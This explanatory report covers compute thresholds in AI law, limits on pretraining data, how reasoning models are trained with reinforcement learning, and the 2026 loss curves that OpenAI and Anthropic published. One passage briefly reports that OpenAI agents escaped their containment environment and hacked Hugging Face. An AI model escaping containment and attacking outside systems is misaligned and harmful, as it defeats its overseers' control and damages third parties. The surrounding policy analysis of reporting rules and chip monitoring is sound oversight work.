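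The disclosure also showed how hard it is to estimate a model's compute from outside. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, on roughly 50,000 H100 chips. He now halved the number of chips. Part of his uncertainty came from the precision of the numbers used in training, which affects how much computer time a given number of operations takes. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the difference is larger on some newer chips.

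### The proposal to lower the threshold

Anthropic had supported California's 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point, but in June 2026 it proposed a threshold one-tenth as high. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies that develop models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI R&D. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for stronger powers, including legal authority for the government to block the release of a model that poses catastrophic risks.

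McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. He believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently, so more of them would fall between the two limits. Both claims are hard to check because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. He acknowledged that publishing even this much put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

A tenfold cut in the threshold would help for only a limited time. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three every year, the new threshold would cover the same abilities in 2028 as the old one did in 2026. Anthropic accepts in its framework that a threshold based on abilities may eventually be needed. The financial conditions would also let a company with little revenue and a modest research budget train a dangerous model without being covered. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need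 for transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a revenue limit of around $100 million, which would have covered more developers.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Pho reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. IT之家 reports that McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. But SB 53 also limits which kinds of harm developers must report, so a lower compute threshold might not have made the incident reportable.

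### Monitoring chips during a pause

Several proposals for an international pause depend on inspectors finding every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. The less compute such a model needs, the harder this becomes. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If it runs at 40% of that speed, the chips needed for a one-year training run are:

| Training run | H100 chips for one year | Approximate power |
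|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 120 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 12 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 1.2 megawatts |

(The power figures assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the data centre.)

A site that draws 120 megawatts is hard to hide, but one that draws 1.2 megawatts uses only about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. An inspector looking for large data centres could easily miss it.

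backslashN, who wrote the LessWrong post, saw this as very bad news for a proposal called Plan A. Under that plan, developers would publish their algorithmic advances, which was supposed to be safe because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If training a frontier model takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller clusters that nobody watches may be enough to do it. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

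Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later methods cut the requirement to a third. A secret project with those methods would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. Monitoring could catch a project of that size. But if methods improved by the same factor two more times, the project would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or fewer than 900 H100s for a year. Publishing the advances would let every secret project use them, so Plan A would need increasingly strict monitoring as research continued. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal allowed for this with a compute limit that would fall over time.

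Another approach is to restrict the research itself. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting all the compute a company uses to make AI more capable, including experiments as well as the final training run. The limit would exclude compute for safety research but err on the side of counting too much, because a company could otherwise relabel its work to avoid the limit. This would address the algorithmic progress that a threshold for single training runs misses, but inspectors would have to know what a company's chips were doing as well as how many it had. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers limits based on prediction loss instead.

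## 2024 to 2025: larger pretraining runs disappoint and reinforcement learning takes over

Lawmakers chose training compute as a measure of danger because they expected developers to keep improving models mainly by enlarging pretraining. In 2024 and 2025, larger pretraining runs stopped being the main source of progress. Human text began to look scarce, some very large runs improved models less than developers had hoped, and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning (RL) could bring large gains without a better base model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) noted that governments were still writing laws around pretraining while growing evidence suggested it "may be hitting a wall".

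### How much text is left

Under DeepMind's rule, a developer with ten times more compute needs about 3.2 times more text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when developers would run out of public text written by people. They later revised the estimate with data from 2024, and reasoned as follows:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median was 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
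2. After removing duplicates, developers can use only 10% to 40% of this text without making their models much worse.
3. Developers can train on the same text several times, which is worth up to five times as much text.

The result is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens of new text. The largest known training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4 times larger each year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would most likely run out of text in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. A training run on 400 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 2,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute. If developers over-trained their models fivefold, they would run out about a year earlier.

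This is later than the 2024 or 2025 date Fodor had cited, partly because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and other selected sources.

Repeating text helps less each time, because the model has already learned much of what it can from that text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text, or adding computer code, could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. But even unlimited repetition was only as useful as having 3 to 15 times as much text without repetition. Villalobos and colleagues used a maximum of five times, because reaching the higher figures would take so many passes through the text that training would be very inefficient.

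They also considered other sources:

- Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Private messages and closed social networks hold quadrillions of tokens. Using them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and would seriously violate people's privacy.
- Models can write training text themselves. This had worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the result.

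Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably overcome the shortage. But they also wrote that models would probably have to learn from interacting with the real world eventually to surpass human knowledge of it. Millidge similarly argued that a model can't settle untested questions by reading alone.

### The cost of another tenfold increase

Even with enough text, each increase in scale costs more and improves the model less. The table applies Epoch's corrected version of the Chinchilla formula to training runs that use GPT-4's estimated compute or more. It assumes 20 tokens per parameter and, as before, H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed.

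| Training compute (FLOP) | Text needed (tokens) | H100 chips for one year | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 8.4 trillion | 1,700 | 0.082 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 26 trillion | 17,000 | 0.055 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 84 trillion | 170,000 | 0.036 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 265 trillion | 1.7 million | 0.024 |

Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor, so each added chip brings about a fifteenth of the benefit of a chip added in the previous step. Better methods can lessen this drop, and, as Branwen argued, small reductions in loss may matter a great deal. But a company can pay for the next step only if customers notice the difference.

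### The disappointments of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had fallen short of the companies' hopes. OpenAI's model, Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 and was not reliably better at programming.

Scaling laws predict loss, and a model can disappoint its makers even if its loss falls exactly as predicted. Many readers took the reports of disappointing models to mean that the laws had failed, but the reports relied on unnamed employees and didn't give the losses. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5, and the figures it published in 2026 show that this model predicted text better than the ones before it.

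Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, told a machine learning conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end. He said that compute was still growing but the supply of text was not keeping up, because there was only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. He mentioned agents, text written by models, and more computation when a model answers a question as possible successors to pretraining.

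He went further in his November 2025 interview with Patel, saying that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that making models a hundred times larger would transform what they could do. Scaling had appealed to companies as a fairly safe way to spend money, because they knew the recipe and could expect a better model from more compute and data, which research doesn't assure.

Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. A model might do brilliantly on a programming test, yet introduce a second bug when a user asked it to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspected that companies were choosing RL tasks that resembled the tests, perhaps unintentionally. In 2023, he had expected a good enough predictor to extrapolate from ordinary people to a person of exceptional wisdom. That would require very good generalisation,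 so his view had changed considerably.

Raschka disagreed that pretraining had stopped working. He thought it had only become boring, while new RL methods got most of the attention.

### What GPT-4.5 gained

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company pretrained it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 knew more than the smaller GPT-4o. By OpenAI's figures, it correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. People who compared the two models' answers preferred GPT-4.5's for 57% of everyday questions and 63% of professional ones. But it solved only 37% of the problems in AIME, a difficult American school maths contest, while o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, solved 87%. OpenAI also charged developers 30 times as much for text sent to GPT-4.5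 as for text sent to GPT-4o, and it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within months.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarises a later conversation in which OpenAI staff discussed the project. They said that the scarcity of good new data, rather than compute, now limited the best models they could produce. They estimated that language models needed about 100,000 times as much data as people to learn the same things. They expected to combine many small improvements of 10% or 20% in data efficiency. At 10% each, closing the gap would take about 120 improvements.

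The team still considered pretraining the foundation for later progress. Lowering the pretraining loss had improved the model at almost everything, while teaching it to reason better in one field often had not helped in others.

### How developers train a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

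1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The model writes several solutions to each problem, including its working.
3. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable.
5. The updated model writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

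In a popular version called GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced, the size of each correction depends on how a solution compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training pushes strongly towards the two successes and weakly away from the six failures. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

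They also limit how far one update can change the model, because a few lucky answers could otherwise distort it. A common setting removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it is 20% higher than it was when the model wrote the solution.

The reward depends only on the result, so nobody has to write out the working for the model to copy. If checking a calculation or abandoning a bad approach makes success more likely, training reinforces these habits. Longer working also gives the model more computation, so it could do Cotton-Barratt's huge division over thousands of tokens instead of having to answer at once.

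This training also addresses two weaknesses of next-token prediction. Under teacher forcing, a model never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In RL, it continues from its own output, and training can reward it for recovering, which makes LeCun's problem of compounding errors less serious. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's maze, a model that writes out its reasoning could trace the path backwards from the goal before naming the first step.

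### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3

OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, three researchers who worked on o1 discussed how it backtracks while working through a problem. They had also found a new kind of scaling law, in which the same model's results improve steadily as it spends more computation on its answer.

OpenAI kept the details of the training secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025. It trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it to imitate examples. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its working grew much longer during training without any instruction to do so. But R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned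 the base model on a small set of readable solutions and then used RL.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. It used roughly ten times as much compute as for o1 and still saw clear gains. OpenAI also trained o3 to decide when and how to use tools, such as web search or a program that runs code.

The table gives the scores that companies reported for their own models when the models did not use tools. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, on which guessing would score 25%.

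| Model | Release | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12% | 54% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 74% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 80% | 72% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 37% | 71% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92% | 83% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in both tests, so greater scale helped. It nearly matched R1 on the science questions, which require a lot of knowledge, but it solved fewer than half as many of the contest problems, which require long calculations. Models have since come close to perfect scores on both tests.

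### Same loss, different abilities

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from RL, because o1 and o3 might also have had better base models. Figures that became public at the end of 2026 largely rule this out. In December Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses that OpenAI had published with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, and did the same for Anthropic's own models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the numbers:

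| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Each company measured loss on its own text, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's.)

A capability index combines many tests into one score. It uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty from the models' results. A good result on a hard test therefore raises the score more than a good result on an easy one. On the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's version includes many of the company's own tests, and *Epoch AI*, a set of notes, warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.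 They are close, however, for o1 and o3, which Epoch AI scores at 142.7 and 147.1.

The base models behind o3 and GPT-4o predicted OpenAI's test text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either, but it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. Its reduction in loss equaled more than a year of progress at the rate of 0.022 a year that Cotra and Denain found for 2022 to early 2026. If further reductions had raised the score at the same rate, OpenAI would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 through pretraining alone. Kaplan pointed out that a limit on pretraining loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

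Anthropic's Claude models followed the same pattern. All three, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had a loss of 0.279, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. Most of the increase came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

This is strong evidence that most of the gain came from outside pretraining, but it doesn't isolate RL's contribution. Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, and developers may have improved their fine-tuning data. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with "much of the gain" from GPT-4o to o3.

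The loss figures are also limited, because OpenAI measured them on a small amount of its own code, and a base model could improve at mathematics without predicting that code any better. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the shape of OpenAI's whole series might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted it. The possible problem with the tokenizer matters less here, because it concerns the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and all four OpenAI models in the table came after that. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining.

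The index may also favour reasoning models, because tests are easiest to build around questions with clear answers, which are the questions RL trains models to solve. Someone who mainly wanted good writing might have found the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 much smaller, or even preferred GPT-4.5.

Industry-wide trends support both the gain and this reservation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. After they appeared, the leading score on Epoch's index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points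 a year for models without reasoning.

The three measures relied heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code in WeirdML and have no other tools, and developers had not focused on this situation in RL. Epoch could have missed a change because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models. But the result is consistent with the OpenAI GPT-4.5 team's complaint that gains in reasoning often stayed within one field.

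### Does RL create abilities or draw them out?

If two models built on equally good base models can differ by 22 points, either RL taught the better one something new, or its base model could already do many of the same tasks but rarely did. If RL only brings out abilities learned in pretraining, progress will eventually depend on better base models again.

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had been through RL on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with pictures. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of maths and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved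 about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After RL, it has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three:

| Model | Average solved with one attempt | Average solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | Nearly 100% |
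| After RL | 63% | 70% |

RL has made the model far more useful but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues saw both effects during a single training run. The share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On AIME, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version could.

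The base model could have solved some problems by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases from AIME, at least one solution was properly reasoned. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

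They then found that the base model already gave a high probability to solutions written by its RL-trained version. This suggests that RL had selected among ways of reasoning the base model already had, though the check covered only two problems. Six RL methods gave similar results, and making the trained model's answers more varied did not close the gap.

Distillation did expand the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This may seem surprising, since RL is supposed to discover new methods and imitation only to copy them. The distilled model got its new methods from R1, but the experiment doesn't show whether R1 had learned them through RL or from its own, much larger pretraining.

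Other researchers reported that RL can teach a model to solve problems its base model cannot. In the ProRL project in 2025, a team at Nvidia used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model often succeeded. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so this was not a test of RL on an ordinary base model.

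*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, also from 2025, controlled more carefully what the model knew. Researchers invented operations on strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model each one separately. They then used RL to train it on problems that combined two operations. The model learned to combine more than two, which ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions did not achieve. Because the model had to know the separate operations first, the result supports a middle position, that RL builds new skills out of those learned in earlier training.

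*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond what its base model can do, in this case with a curriculum, a chosen order of problems. This can help because in standard RL a model learns nothing from a problem until one of its attempts succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will almost always contain only failures. Training on easier problems first can teach the model some of the steps, until it solves the hard one often enough for RL to work.

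The two sides differ partly over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so in principle a base model can write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and base their argument on the fact that base models succeed within about a thousand attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is convincing for a single contest problem, but less so for longer work. If a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the whole task once in ten billion attempts. If RL raises the chance per step to 95%, the model will complete the task 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice the ability to do the whole task is new.

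The amount of RL also matters. Yue and colleagues studied small models after fairly short training, and left open whether models given much more RL would eventually overtake their base models. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had used about as much compute for RL on its model Grok 4 as for pretraining. At that scale, RL takes up a large share of the training compute, even if it still mostly draws on what the model learned from predicting text.

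## 2026: prediction loss falls quickly again

OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting text in 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning (RL) brought most of the visible progress. They began improving quickly again early in 2026. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and the newest predicted text far better than any before them. He proposed that companies agree not to lower the loss past certain limits until they understand their models better. Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own figures and several objections.

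### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured every model on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of the training data. The table combines the values already given with the newer ones that 机器之心 lists, converted as before.

| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
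| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly a better predictor than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so much of the drop came with the models after GPT-5.5. Over a passage of 100 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra assigns the true text about 1.6 million times the probability that GPT-4o does.

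Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who work at METR, fitted two straight lines to the series, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would have needed six and a half years to get from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's at the old rate, but would need only 11 months at the new one.

The ratio of seven is uncertain. With so few models after the break, it depends on how one draws the trend, and METR's range is 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR left the internal model out of the fit. OpenAI also acknowledged that its set of test code is small. The chart plots loss against dates, so it cannot show whether OpenAI found better methods or paid for larger runs. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same chart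 with training compute on the horizontal axis.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's loss also fell in 2026, but with a less obvious break. These are some of the values that 机器之心 took from the charts in Kaplan's article, with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index where the report gives them:

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not given |
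| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | not given |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
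| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The last of these is the strongest model that Anthropic uses internally. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November. The second rate is somewhat too high because it compares a model on the date of its announcement with one that Anthropic has not yet announced.

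Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 cannot be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, because each company measures loss on its own code and, as Faisal (2026) puts it in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, in its own units. The units differ partly because Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If tokens were the only difference and the two models predicted equally well, Anthropic's tokenizer would have to produce 3.2 times as many tokens as OpenAI's. That seems too many, so either Anthropic's test code is much more predictable or the company does not count loss per token.

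According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan says that only the slopes can be compared. Even the slopes need some care, because a tokenizer that cuts text into twice as many tokens halves both the loss and the speed at which it falls. Using percentages avoids that problem, but the two sets of code still differ. Before 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year and Anthropic's by 6% or 7%. In 2026, OpenAI's has fallen at about 17% a year, and so has Anthropic's if we include its internal model of November. This rough comparison agrees with an update to METR's analysis, in which METR says that OpenAI's break may look sharper partly because its loss had been so flat before.

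### Why did the loss fall?

OpenAI's figures suggest that larger training runs alone don't explain the fall in loss. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and had a loss 0.034 lower. If each further tenfold increase brought the same improvement, a developer would need about 2,400 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach GPT-6.2 Astra's loss. That is roughly 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 40 million H100 chips running for a year. OpenAI must also have found better methods or data.

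This argument would be weaker if OpenAI did not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a concern that Mowshowitz reports. Suppose the newer tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, so each token carries more of the loss. On the new scale, GPT-4's loss would be 0.91 / 0.95 = 0.958, and GPT-4.5 would have improved on it by 0.082. Reaching 0.761 would then take about 25 times GPT-4.5's compute, which would be enormous but not absurd. The correction would also mean that OpenAI's loss fell faster before 2026 than the chart suggests, but it would not remove the steep fall afterwards unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

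The pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw thinks that public information explains most of the break (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). For two years, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining. In about March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, longer than the three or four months that outsiders usually think the largest training runs take. This would have left OpenAI time to fix its problems, apply two years of ordinary improvements and then scale up, perhaps several times, with compute it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the baseline for judging other explanations and criticises METR for leaving it out.

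If gw is right, much of the fall is a one-off, and the loss should keep falling, but more slowly, once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Anthropic's figures give this some support, because Anthropic had no such pause and its loss shows a milder break from the earlier trend.

AI systems that help with research would have a more lasting effect, since better models would speed up the work on their successors. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to help from AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also concerns the finished models'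 abilities, which RL could have improved without lowering the loss.

The fall might also be smaller than it appears, because OpenAI tested its models only on code. The researcher Toby Ord objected that developers have focused more on code when training recent models, so these models would predict code better even if they had improved less at everything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous choices that may improve pretraining.

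Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured their base models' losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. Models that predicted one kind of text well also tended to predict the others well, so he concluded that the choice of code matters little. His evidence is reassuring but indirect. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and a much larger model will usually predict every kind of text better. The same pattern could therefore hold across his models even if one company had moved its training towards code and improved mainly there.

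Ord's broader suspicion, that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact, is harder to test. Noise from a small test set would be unlikely to make one model after another look better, but a systematic error could, for example if newer models had trained on code very similar to the test code. However, Anthropic's loss also fell, on different code, so the improvement is less likely to be an illusion. Most plausibly, OpenAI caught up after two poor years of pretraining while research at the leading companies was also getting somewhat faster. OpenAI could test the remaining doubts by publishing the same series for ordinary prose, with the compute for each model.

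### Better data or better models

Apart from using more compute, a developer can lower the loss with better training text or with a better model and training method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much each had contributed between 2019 and 2025. (Patel is the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever.)

For each year, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text collection. They then trained models using different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model, and differed in network design, training algorithm and many settings. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers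 filtered it with a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han could not fairly compare the models by their loss on one fixed text, because they had trained them on different collections. They used OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and repeated the training runs to reduce the noise. They found that:

- better data gave the same performance for 12.0 times less compute
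- better recipes gave the same performance for 3.7 times less compute.

The gains from new recipes and new data were mostly independent, so a new recipe did not need new data to work. The sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the savings in compute multiply, they come to a factor of about 44 over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

These figures are for runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a two-millionth of GPT-4's estimated compute. A single H100 could finish one in about seven hours. Patel and Han themselves doubt that the ratio holds for large models, for two reasons. A small network has little capacity, so it gains a lot from filtering, whereas a large one can learn from lots of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and training on it dozens of times may produce a worse model than training on more text of lower quality. This shortage matters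 especially now that companies train some models on up to 100 times as much text as DeepMind's rule recommends.

The experiment also misses the main benefit of better recipes, which is that they make it possible to use more compute. At very large scale, training tends to become unstable, run out of memory or take too long, and much research on models has gone into removing these obstacles. Such improvements save little or nothing in a seven-hour run.

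The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could make much of this progress in data by trial and error. They could change the training text, train a small model and see whether it does better. If data matters as much as Patel and Han found, AI could speed up progress in pretraining without any new theory. But Patel and Han did not test model-written text, which companies now use widely. If such text helps only a little, further gains from data would have to come mostly from better filtering of a fixed supply of human text, and those gains would eventually stop.

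### Why two capability indices show no matching break

The evidence is mixed on whether finished models also improved faster once the loss was falling quickly. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. Scores on Anthropic's index did rise faster: by about 22 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, and then by 16.4 points in the five months from Fable 5 to the internal model of November. That comparison exaggerates the change, as it did for the loss, because Anthropic has not released the November model.

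In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested why the other two indices show no break. A model's score depends on how well its base model predicts text and on how much it gains from writing more tokens before it answers. The indices let a model write as many tokens as are useful, so progress at using tokens can raise the score while the loss stays almost the same. The balance between these two factors has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

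This could hide a break. Suppose that in 2025 a company's models gained 12 points from better use of tokens and 2 from a lower loss, and in 2026 they gained 4 points from better use of tokens and 10 from a lower loss. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though the lower loss contributed five times as much in the second.

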